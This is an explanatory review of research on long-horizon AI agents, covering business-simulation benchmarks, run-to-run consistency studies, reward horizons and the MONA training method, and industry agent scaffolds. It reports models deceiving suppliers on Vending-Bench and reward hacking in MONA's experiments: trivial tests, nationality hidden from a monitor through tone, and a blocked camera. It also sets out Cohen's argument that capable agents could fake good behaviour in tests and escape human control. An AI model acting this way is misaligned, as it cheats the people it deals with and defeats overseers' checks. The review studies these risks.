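The instructions may have made Sonnet's behaviour worse. They told every model to run several contracts at once when possible, even though this splits employees' time and can make them miss every deadline. Opus 4.6 worked out on its own that one contract at a time was better. YC-Bench therefore partly measures whether a model can depart from poor guidance, as Devstral-small did when it mostly ignored the reordered repair plan.

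Scratchpad use was the strongest predictor of success, according to He and colleagues. The three best models did use it often, but Sonnet wrote notes more often than GLM-5 and did far worse. Notes can only help if the model records the right things and then acts on them. Seeing more history didn't reliably help either. Of the four models that He and colleagues tested with longer histories, three did best with 30 turns and worse with 40 or 50, while GPT-5.4 did best with the original 20.

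The paper also attributes 47% of bankruptcies to adversarial clients. But 6 of the 14 bankruptcies would be 43% and 7 would be 50%, so the figure may instead refer to failed contracts, which the paper separately breaks down by cause.

### Vending machines

The first version of the vending-machine test, *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), had already cast doubt on lack of memory as the main cause of failure. Models ordered stock, set prices and paid daily fees for a simulated machine. Even those that usually made a profit had runs that failed, in which they misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got caught in irrelevant loops from which they rarely recovered. These failures had no clear relation to when the model's context filled up.

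In the current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the model starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, deliveries may arrive late, and customers may demand refunds. The leaders in September 2026 had these average balances over five runs.

| Model | Final balance | Reported spread |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | ± $1,074 |
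| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | ± $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ± $1,181 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | ± $1,338 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 | ± $1,604 |

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added three newer models later that month, with six runs each. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235. Opus 5.5 earned less than the older Opus 5. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly four times Astra's result.

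Andon Labs traced the weak results of an older model, GPT-5.1, mostly to misplaced trust. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* quotes Andon Labs' account of a run in which the model paid a supplier before receiving an order specification, then found that the supplier had gone out of business. GPT-5.1 also bought cans of soda for $2.40 each. A longer plan built on the same trust would have repeated these errors of judgement.

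A high balance isn't always a sign of good planning, because the score counts money however the model obtained it. Andon Labs found that the three newest models it tested all deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Real suppliers might respond to such deception by stopping deliveries or suing.

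### Three runs and an invented economy

Three runs per model can reveal only large differences. A model with a 50% risk of bankruptcy would survive all three one time in eight, so three runs without a bankruptcy don't show that a model's risk is low. The $60,000 gap between Opus 4.6 and GLM-5 also means little, because one of Opus's runs ended with $750,000 and the other two must have averaged about $1.53 million. The gap between Opus and Gemini 3 Flash is more convincing, since even Opus's worst run earned nearly twice Flash's average. He et al. also report that the models' relative performance was similar across the three seeds.

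If the spreads reported with the vending-machine results are standard deviations, Astra's lead over Opus 5 is about four times its standard error, but the $245 difference between Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 could easily be due to chance.

More runs would reduce the effect of luck but wouldn't make the simulated economies more realistic. An agent's score depends partly on how well its habits suit the rules the designers chose. In YC-Bench, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and adversarial clients are the only source of disruption, so a model that identifies the good clients can keep to one strategy for the rest of the year. Vending-Bench 2 gives agents more reason to replan, because a reliable supplier can disappear. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) simulates 500 days of a start-up in a changing market. Its strongest agents wrote programs to forecast customer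 losses and cash under different scenarios.

None of these comparisons varies how far ahead a model plans, or how readily it revises its plan, while keeping the model the same. They can show that one model runs a simulated company better than another, and the recorded runs suggest why. A more direct test would give Sonnet the finished client list and working rules from a successful Opus run. If Sonnet then made a profit, its main difficulty would have been finding or recording a good plan. If it still accepted four contracts on the next turn, the difficulty would be carrying the plan out.

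## Repeated runs: how predictable agents' behaviour is

The business simulations gave each model three to six runs, which is too few to measure how much its behaviour varies. Two studies examined this variation by giving models the same task repeatedly. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a model's error changes from run to run. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents repeat their results and their actions.

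### Consistent and inconsistent errors

The phrase "hot mess" comes from an earlier essay by one of the paper's authors. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) pointed out that an AI could go wrong by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by pursuing no consistent goal at all, as people often do. To find out which kind of failure is more common, Hägele and colleagues split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

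Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. Statisticians usually estimate these by training a model several times on different data. Hägele and colleagues instead took one trained model and normally ran it at least 30 times on each question, with a new random seed each time. They then calculated

error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

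where the sums cover all the questions. The result is 0 if the model makes exactly the same errors in every run, and 1 if all of its error comes from variation between runs.

The tasks were science questions from GPQA, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, software bugs from SWE-bench, and questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025.

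On multiple-choice questions, each run gives a probability for every option. If y puts all the probability on the right option, f is the model's distribution in one run, and f̄ is an average of f over the runs, then

bias² = D(y‖f̄)  and  variance = E[D(f̄‖f)]

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, and E is the average over runs. Two other ways of splitting the error gave similar results. For SWE-bench, the researchers recorded which unit tests (small automatic checks of the code) each repair passed, scoring a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. They then took the average squared distance from a row of all ones.

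### One unit test worked by hand

Suppose the repaired code passes a particular unit test in 90% of runs. The average score is 0.9, so the squared bias is (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01. The variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the two add up to an error of 0.10.

| Runs that pass | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
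| 10% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.1 |

For a pass rate p, the error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so dividing the variance by the error gives an error-incoherence of p. A higher value on this test therefore means that the agent succeeds more often, although the term suggests erratic behaviour. An agent with an error-incoherence of 0.9 passes nine runs out of ten, while one with 0.1 passes only one.

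*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this objection with a more extreme example. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost never wrong, yet nearly all of its error counts as incoherent. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent. In the comments, replies from the paper's side accepted the point about the broken model and conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, because it can mean making few errors, or making similar errors within one run. The current version of the paper uses "error-incoherence".

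Across many tests, error-incoherence can distinguish between agents with the same accuracy. Suppose two agents each pass half of 100 tests on average. One always passes the same 50 and fails the other 50, so its error-incoherence is 0. The other passes every test half the time, so its error-incoherence is 0.5. A developer can look for the skill that the first agent lacks, whereas the second might pass a failed test if it tried again.

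The total doesn't show which tests are unreliable, though. An error-incoherence of 0.5 could also come from 25 tests that the agent passes 90% of the time and two that it never passes. The measure also covers only results, so two runs that pass the same tests in completely different ways count as identical.

### Longer reasoning and more actions

Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how long the models reasoned about them or, on SWE-bench, by how many actions the models took. Every model they tested had higher error-incoherence on questions with longer reasoning or more actions. On SWE-bench, o3-mini had the lowest error-incoherence when it took few actions, but its error-incoherence rose faster with more actions than any other model's, including o4-mini's.

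Questions that take longer are usually harder, so difficulty might explain this pattern. A model that doesn't know the answer to a multiple-choice question may guess differently each time. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* argues that experiments that group questions by reasoning length don't establish that paper's conclusion.

A second comparison controls for differences between questions. Hägele and colleagues split the runs for each SWE-bench bug at the median number of actions, and those for each GPQA question at the median reasoning length. On both benchmarks, the longer runs had substantially higher error-incoherence, although average success was similar in the two halves. On SWE-bench, these results together mean that fewer tests always passed or always failed across the longer runs, and more passed in some runs and failed in others.

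This is good evidence that an agent's longer attempts at a task are less predictable than its shorter ones. It doesn't show that length causes the difference, because the agents determined how long each run lasted. Misunderstanding a bug, for example, may lead an agent both to take more actions and to produce an erratic repair.

Deliberately giving models more room to reason on GPQA had the opposite effect. Accuracy rose, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues think the extra reasoning may help models go back and correct mistakes. The experiment changed only how long models reasoned about science questions, so an agent allowed more actions might behave differently.

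Averaging several answers also made errors more consistent. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. With the figures from the 90% unit test, averaging nine answers would cut the variance from 0.09 to 0.01 and the total error from 0.10 to 0.02. This method suits answers better than actions, because once an agent has sent a payment, it can't average that payment with other attempts.

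### Larger models

Larger models made fewer errors, but those errors were not always more consistent. Hägele and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU and grouped the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. As models grew, error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, a trend the researchers call noisy.

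They found a clearer rise in an artificial task, where they trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks came closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell faster than their variance. They seemed to learn where to go before they learned to follow a steady route there. Error-incoherence also rose with each step. A survey gave a similar result. One group of people ranked animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

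The LessWrong post argues that coherence stayed the same or improved with size in most of the experiments. A reply defending the paper says that error-incoherence rises robustly with size in two of the three settings, and that its link with length is extremely robust. But those two settings are the artificial task and the survey. Only the Qwen3 experiment measured how error-incoherence changes with the size of ordinary language models, and its results were mixed.

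Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Critics objected that results from small models and exam questions are weak evidence about far more capable systems, and one respondent agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications. The paper makes an exception for training that rewards the wrong thing, because a capable model would then learn the wrong goal well and most of its error would be bias.

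### Repeating outcomes, actions and their order

The study by Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University is part of the university's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing and work with files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because they had errors.

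Each agent attempted each task five times. If p̂ is the share of attempts that succeeded, then

outcome consistency = (2p̂ − 1)²

averaged over all the tasks. Five successes or five failures give a score of 1. Four of one and one of the other give 0.36, and a three–two split gives 0.04. The formula treats success and failure alike, so the unit tests with pass rates of 90% and 10% both score 0.64 over many runs, although their error-incoherence is 0.9 and 0.1. With only five attempts, the score flatters erratic agents a little, because an agent with a 50% chance on every task would average 0.2 instead of 0.

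The other two scores compare what agents did. For action types, the researchers calculate how often each kind of action appears in two runs and subtract the difference between these frequencies from 1. For action order, they count the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other:

order consistency = 1 − (number of changes / length of the longer sequence)

Suppose one run searches, reads, edits and tests, while another searches, edits, reads and tests. The pair scores 1 for action types, which match perfectly, and 0.5 for order, which differs in two of four places. Princeton's *Methodology* explains that the comparison covers only successful runs, because failed runs may differ for unrelated reasons.

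The results below come from Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which averages the two benchmarks, and Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA. Each cell gives the average across the 15 agents, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

| Consistency of | Both benchmarks | GAIA only |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | 0.73 (0.55–0.87) | 0.74 (0.58–0.84) |
| Action types | 0.84 (0.77–0.90) | 0.83 (0.71–0.90) |
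| Action order | 0.70 (0.58–0.78) | 0.67 (0.53–0.79) |

An average outcome score of 0.73 means that about 28% to 42% of tasks had mixed results over five attempts. This is a lot of variation, given that the researchers set the models' temperature to zero wherever they could. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and at zero the model always takes the most likely one. Any differences that remain at zero come from sources such as rounding errors in the hardware. Reasoning models don't offer this setting, so they kept their usual randomness.

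Across repeated runs, all 15 agents were more consistent in which types of action they took than in the order they took them, a pattern that Rabanser and colleagues call "what but not when". This is partly a result of the paper's formulas, under which the score for types can never be lower than the score for order, because any difference in the actions also counts as a difference in the sequence. (The *Methodology* page gives a slightly different formula for types, which doesn't guarantee this.) The size of the gap is therefore more informative than its existence. It averaged 0.13, and was wider on GAIA (0.16) than on τ-bench (about 0.10).

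Rabanser and colleagues see the gap as a sign of unstable planning and execution, but it may also be harmless. An agent looking up two unrelated facts can do so in either order, and one browsing the web may change its next step because a page has changed. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that tries different routes may cope better with obstacles, and they suggest leaving out the action scores where this flexibility is useful. A company that has to audit every step would want to keep them.

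### Reliability and accuracy

Consistency makes up a third of Princeton's overall reliability score. Another third is robustness, which measures how much accuracy an agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions. The last third measures how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results.

Rabanser and colleagues report that accuracy rose steadily across models released over 24 months, while reliability improved only slightly. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Among the 15 agents, the least accurate completed 16.7% of the tasks and had a reliability score of 0.69, while the most accurate completed 80.0% and scored 0.85.

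These figures make reliability seem further behind accuracy than it is, because reliability started much closer to its maximum. Reliability still lags, as the most accurate agent was 76% closer to perfect accuracy than the least accurate agent, but only 52% closer to perfect reliability.

An agent can also be consistent because it keeps failing. On τ-bench, Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page gives an accuracy of 20.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.76, while its *GPT-5.2* page gives an accuracy of 60.3% but a consistency of only 0.80. Repeated failure may help explain why some agents on GAIA had more consistent outcomes on harder tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a task in more ways.

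Agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how consistently they fail, which is a reason to measure reliability separately. One objection is that this is unnecessary because an agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only at perfect accuracy, which current agents have not reached.

The researchers fixed two problems for the final version of the study. Four readers had noticed that the original formula for outcome consistency gave a score of zero to every task with mixed results, so four successes out of five scored the same as three. The researchers had also found that agents could reach the answers to GAIA questions in a file on the test system and on websites that had copied the benchmark.

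Small differences between agents still mean little. On τ-bench's 26 tasks, one failure on a task that an agent otherwise always completes lowers its outcome consistency by about 0.025. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review that adopts the same dimensions of reliability, warns that rankings of agents depend on the sample of tasks, their mix of difficulty and the judge. Rabanser and colleagues also used only one scaffold for each benchmark, so another scaffold might produce a different ranking.

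### Knowing when an agent will fail

An inconsistent agent would be easier to use if it could tell which of its attempts had failed. After each task, Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100. They then checked these ratings for calibration and discrimination. A well-calibrated agent succeeds, for example, on about 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. An agent discriminates well if it is more confident when it has succeeded than when it has failed.

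Calibration improved in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse. Across both benchmarks, the agents' discrimination scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.75, where 0.5 is no better than chance, and the agent with the highest accuracy scored 0.54.

An agent can therefore estimate its overall success rate fairly well and still fail to identify which results a person should check. Confidence reported at the end of a task can help someone decide whether to accept a code fix, but it comes too late to stop a refund the agent has already paid.

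### Longer runs and longer plans

Hägele and colleagues found more variation in longer runs, but an agent that plans only its next step, such as the ReAct agents Rabanser and colleagues tested on GAIA, can also have a long run. Neither study varied how far ahead an agent planned or whether it could change its plan, so neither shows that a longer planning horizon makes behaviour less predictable or that a fixed plan makes it more predictable.

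Writing the plan first probably isn't enough to make runs alike. Suppose a task has ten independent choices, and at each one the model picks one option 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Two runs agree on any one choice with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and on all ten with probability 0.82¹⁰, or about 14%. If the model makes the same ten choices in a written plan, the probability is still 14%. It rises only if writing the plan makes the model choose more consistently, or if both runs follow the same stored plan.

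A stored plan also makes outcomes more consistent, but if the plan is wrong, the agent may fail every time. Replanning could either increase or reduce consistency. Hägele and colleagues note that variation tends to build up over a run unless something corrects it, and an agent can correct it by revising its plan after a failed test. But replanning too often can add instability, as the Crafter experiments suggested.

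## Training agents to optimise over a shorter horizon

Developers can also influence how an agent plans through the rewards they use to train it. Reinforcement learning makes an agent more likely to repeat actions that led to reward. The reward horizon is the number of steps of reward that an action gets credit for. If the horizon is one step, an action gets credit only for its immediate reward, but if the horizon covers the whole task, an action can get credit for a reward that arrives hundreds of steps later.

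### Reward horizon and planning horizon

The planning horizon is how far ahead an agent plans while it is working. An agent can have a long planning horizon and a short reward horizon, or the reverse.

Suppose an agent needs thirty commands to fix the email bug. If its developers reward it only when the finished repair passes the tests, and credit that reward to every command, its reward horizon is 30, but it may still work in a ReAct loop and choose one command at a time. If a reviewer instead scores each command immediately, and nothing later changes the score, the reward horizon is 1. But the agent will still learn to plan all thirty steps if the reviewer gives high scores for writing out a full plan at the start.

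Setting the discount factor γ to 0 during training gives a reward horizon of one step. Jiang and colleagues lowered γ to protect an agent from errors in its model of the world. The proposals below shorten the horizon because the reward itself may be wrong, in which case an agent could get a high reward by doing something nobody wants.

### The case against capable long-horizon agents

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued that governments should not permit developers to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents". Kraus, interviewing Cohen on a podcast, quoted their definition of such an agent as an algorithm that is designed to produce plans and prefers one plan to another when it expects the first to serve a goal better over a long time horizon. Cohen's main example was an agent trained by reinforcement learning with a long reward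 horizon.

The argument starts from the premise that a very capable agent trained to maximise reward will be good at obtaining it. People can withhold the reward, for example by switching the agent off, so the agent can expect more reward if it takes an opportunity to remove their control.

Suppose an agent normally earns one point per step. It could instead spend 20 steps taking control of its reward, earning nothing, and then earn two points per step. Over n steps, this brings 2(n − 20) points instead of n, which is more only if n is greater than 40. With a reward horizon of 10 steps, the attempt would earn nothing, so training would never favour it.

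Another premise is that tests can't reliably detect this behaviour. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a note from the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI), where Cohen was a research fellow, explains why. If testers give an agent a real opportunity to escape human control, it might succeed. If they fake the opportunity, a capable agent may recognise the test and behave well until its developers release it. Cohen told Kraus that fake opportunities could work for years on agents that don't recognise them, then fail on the first agents that do.

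Cohen and colleagues also want strict controls on the resources needed to build such agents. Cohen accepts that some long-term planning agents would be harmless or even "magnificent", but says nobody knows how to build one that could escape human control but wouldn't. *Position* (2025) proposes regulating AI agents based on the sequences of actions they take autonomously. Such rules would also cover an agent that was trained with a short reward horizon but works alone for a long time.

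### Inconsistent errors and the need for foresight

The argument assumes that the agent pursues reward consistently. If errors become less consistent in longer runs, as Hägele and colleagues found, an agent may be too erratic to sustain a deception over hundreds of steps. But they made an exception for training that rewards the wrong thing, which is what concerns Cohen and colleagues. An inconsistent agent is also still hard to test, because one that tries to escape once in a thousand opportunities has about a 90% chance of passing a hundred tests in a row.

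A more practical objection is that useful work needs foresight. In YC-Bench, the best models built up trust with a few clients, which paid off only later in the year. Training that counted only the next contract's profit would give an agent no reason to build that trust.

Cohen accepts that short horizons limit what an agent can do. In his own design, "Boxed Myopic AI", which he described to Kraus, an agent talks to a person in a sealed room. The agent's training counts only the reward it receives before the door opens, so it gains nothing by affecting the world outside. But it can't deal directly and rapidly with the outside economy. *The loss of control of AI* (Cohen, 2026), the summary of a talk, lists myopia among solutions that "appear to unavoidably reduce the system's capability". Cohen suggests that countries will need to coordinate, because developers who accept this loss would otherwise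 fall behind those who don't.

### How MONA rewards an action

In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to keep some foresight while training agents over a short horizon. Their method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (MONA), is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an unwanted strategy that requires at least two coordinated steps.

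Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action to increase the discounted sum of its immediate reward and all later ones. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgement. The agent takes an action a in state s and receives an immediate reward, r_I(s, a). An overseer, which may be a person or another model, then estimates how much the action has improved the prospects for the rest of the task, without seeing what happens next. This estimate is the approval reward, r_A(s, a). Training treats the step as a complete task of its own and adjusts the action to increase

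r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

The rewards for an agent's next action don't change the credit it gets for the previous one. For example, when a coding agent writes a good test to reproduce a bug, the test doesn't fix the bug, but an overseer can approve it because it will help later.

Under this objective, an agent gains nothing by preparing a trick that pays off at a later step, but it can still gain by making its current action look better than it is. Farquhar and colleagues expect these single-step hacks to be easier to detect, but say other methods are needed to deal with them.

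### Writing tests and judging loans

"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" compares MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three artificial environments, using the same rewards for both methods. In two of the environments, the agent is the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and the tasks have only two steps.

In the coding task, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for thoroughness. After about 500 training steps, the agent trained in the ordinary way had learned to write one trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already sorted, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. It earned less training reward but did better on a separate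 set of thorough tests. The researchers had told the model to act as a "bad programmer" because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve, so the size of the gain is weak evidence about normal use.

In the loan task, the agent summarised an application without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers made the correct answers match the applicant's nationality every time, but match whether income exceeded expenses only 70% of the time. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so the best average score without using nationality was

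0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

The MONA agent scored about 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher, although a monitoring model found almost no mention of nationality in its summaries. This agent had learned to convey nationality through tone. It wrote favourably about the debts of a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it warned that she had very little disposable income. Swapping nationalities greatly reduced the ordinary agent's score but did not change the MONA agent's.

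The monitor probably didn't cause the agent to hide its reasoning, because the model already tended to avoid the subject of nationality before training. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward so that mentioning nationality earned points, and the agent still conveyed nationality through tone.

### Blocking the camera

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, does not use a language model. An agent on a four-by-four grid earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. It should push in only one box, and a camera ends the task when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole.

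Farquhar and colleagues varied the reward horizon from one step to the full 50. When the approval contained no errors, the one-step agent behaved as intended, but agents with long horizons learned to block the camera. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task reliably.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results for neural networks from the data the original researchers released, and adds experiments with an imperfect overseer.

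| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The perfect approval came from a program that had already worked out the intended solution. The 99.9% result therefore shows that a one-step reward horizon is enough when the overseer knows the right answer. Overseers seldom know the right answer for work that people want to delegate.

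All three environments were built to provoke reward hacking, so they don't show how common it is elsewhere. In a fourth environment, two agents bid against each other in auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this but went back to competitive bidding, as they did under MONA. The researchers blame the training setup and call the test inconclusive.

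### Learned approval and frontier agents

Heath's learned approval is closer to what a developer could provide. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely a move was to belong to intended behaviour or to hacking, and the approval was the difference between their estimates. No agent hacked in any version, but even the best one failed the task most of the time, and Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no chance to hack. The best agent had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most versions were run only once. With more training, the agent might have learned to do the task or to hack.

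What the approval is based on matters as well as its accuracy. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model made the decision from the agent's summary. Hacking returned, because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the copy. To avoid this, an overseer has to judge whether an action looks sensible and ignore how it turned out. An overseer who approves actions purely by their final results recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

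Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that developers have not tested related methods in frontier systems, but calls myopic training with approval a "notable exception", citing the MONA experiments. Those experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model from 2024, for two steps at a time, and Heath used no language model as the agent. Neither study tested an agent that makes dozens of tool calls, so they don't show whether an overseer could judge each step of a long software repair well enough for those judgments to be used in training. Farquhar and colleagues themselves advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025. They considered the harm from reward hacking still limited and recommended better monitoring first.

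### Predictability and its price

A short reward horizon makes it easier to foresee what kinds of strategy an agent will learn, because training encourages only steps that already look good to the overseer. It can also make the agent's written work a better guide to its behaviour. The MONA agent's loan summaries showed what its decisions were based on, while the ordinary agent's summaries concealed the main reason. Neither study measured whether the agent acts more consistently from one run to the next. It might not, because an overseer might approve of several next steps equally and leave the choice to chance.

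The drawback of MONA is that the agent is unlikely to learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognise. When the Go program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of its moves looked like a blunder to top players but later proved brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have had difficulty producing that move. How much performance is lost depends on the overseer's approval. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the true long-term value of each action under the best possible policy, MONA finds an optimal policy. They also prove that if approval reflects what would happen if an expert took over after the action, the agent does at least as well as that expert.

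Training on approval alone also removes a way to correct the overseer's mistakes. A reviewer of the email repair might approve of converting the name at the wrong point in the code because it looks reasonable. When tests later failed, ordinary reinforcement learning would make the agent less likely to repeat that edit in future, but MONA would not. The agent could still react to a failed test while working.

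A reward horizon of several steps is a possible compromise, but its effects are hard to predict. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small example in which an agent that optimises one step ahead earns 91 points and one that optimises two steps ahead loses 91. An agent can also begin a hack by chance and then need only a few more steps to profit from it. In Camera Dropbox, longer horizons remained safe when the agent needed more boxes to block the camera. Outside such a test, developers don't know how many steps the shortest hack would take, so they would have to guess and set the horizon well below that number.

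## Reports from agents in use

Companies that build coding agents have published accounts of how they set up the agents for jobs that last hours or days. These accounts cover bigger jobs and newer models than most of the experiments do. But the companies chose which projects to write about, and they usually changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell what difference the planning made.

### Plans that wait for approval

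Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a Plan Mode, in which it reads the code and writes a plan but changes nothing until the user approves. This lets the user correct a misunderstanding before the agent builds on it. However, the approved plan reflects only what the agent knew at the start, and the agent may add steps once it begins work.

Other agents wait for approval in the middle of a job. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes an agent that keeps a factory stocked with parts. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and waits three weeks for the goods. The software records the result of each step, so after a crash the agent skips the steps it has completed. The record doesn't keep the plan up to date, so if the supplier raises the price after the order, the agent still has to work out what to do.

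Osmani judges in *Agentic Autonomy Levels* that software engineers most often give an agent a bounded task with a clear definition of "done" and stay close enough to interrupt. Osmani also notes that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can pass some approvals to a separate reviewer agent instead of a person.

### Task lists and progress files

When a job is too long to fit in the model's context, the agent needs a plan it can read in the next session. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes a scaffold with two agents. An "initializer" runs once to prepare the project, and a coding agent then works over a series of sessions. In each session, the coding agent makes some progress and leaves notes in a progress file, which it reads in the next session along with the code's change history.

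According to a talk summary from AI Engineer, a conference organiser, the initializer turns a request such as "build a Slack clone" into a list of features, each with a flag that records whether it passes its tests. Anthropic stored the list in JSON, a structured data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite it in that format. The list therefore stays largely fixed, while the agent decides in each session how to build the next feature.

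Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish work early as it neared its perceived context limit, so Anthropic's scaffold for long jobs cleared the context and started a fresh agent with a handover file. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, and Anthropic later removed the resets and had the scaffold summarise older history instead. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives the resets as an example of how assumptions built into a scaffold about a model's weaknesses can go out of date.

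### A planner, a builder and a tester

InfoQ (2026) reported in April 2026 on an Anthropic design with three agents. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full product description. The engineer who built the scaffold told the planner to leave out detailed technical steps, because a mistake in them would spread through everything built on them. A generator then builds one feature at a time. Before each round of work, it agrees with an evaluator on what the finished feature must do, and the evaluator tests the running program afterwards. The agents plan features far ahead but commands only a short way ahead, much as in the hierarchical mode of Oota and colleagues.

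Anthropic compared this design with a single agent by asking each for a program that makes simple video games. The planner's description had 16 features over ten rounds, and one round had 27 test criteria. The engineer could play the resulting game, although a wall blocked part of a level. In the single agent's version, the characters didn't respond to the controls.

The three-agent run cost more than 20 times as much as the single-agent run. Anthropic reports no single-agent run with the same budget, so the comparison can't separate the value of planning from the value of extra work and testing. The planner also enlarged the task, so the two runs built different products. The engineer who designed the scaffold judged the results.

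With Opus 4.6, the engineer removed the separate rounds and moved the testing to the end. The generator then worked coherently on a music program for over two hours of a run that took about four hours and cost $124. The evaluator still found that some central features appeared in the interface but didn't work. For example, the user couldn't drag audio clips. The engineer kept the planner because without it the generator started building immediately and produced fewer features. Because the engineer removed the rounds at the same time as the model changed, it is unclear whether Opus 4.5 could also have managed without them.

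### Planners and workers at Cursor

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, tried several ways of organising larger groups of agents. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) describes hundreds of agents working on a single project and writing over a million lines of code. Cursor initially thought planning ahead would be too rigid, so its agents coordinated as equals through a shared file. The agents blocked one another's access to the file, and twenty of them did roughly the work of one to three. They also avoided difficult tasks.

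Cursor then tried a separate planner that wrote the whole plan at the start. Cursor explains in a follow-up post that the group could move only as fast as its slowest worker, and agents that went in a bad direction couldn't correct themselves until the next round. The next version replaced the separate planner with a single agent that planned and handed out tasks continuously and didn't have to write a plan down or keep to one. That agent had too many jobs, delegated too little and declared the project complete too early.

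Cursor settled on a tree of planners. A planner at the top divides the goal among sub-planners, which create tasks for workers. In the January version, a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete, according to Willison's (2026) blog post *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. Cursor also dropped an agent that combined the other agents' changes because, according to The Decoder, it caused more bottlenecks than it removed.

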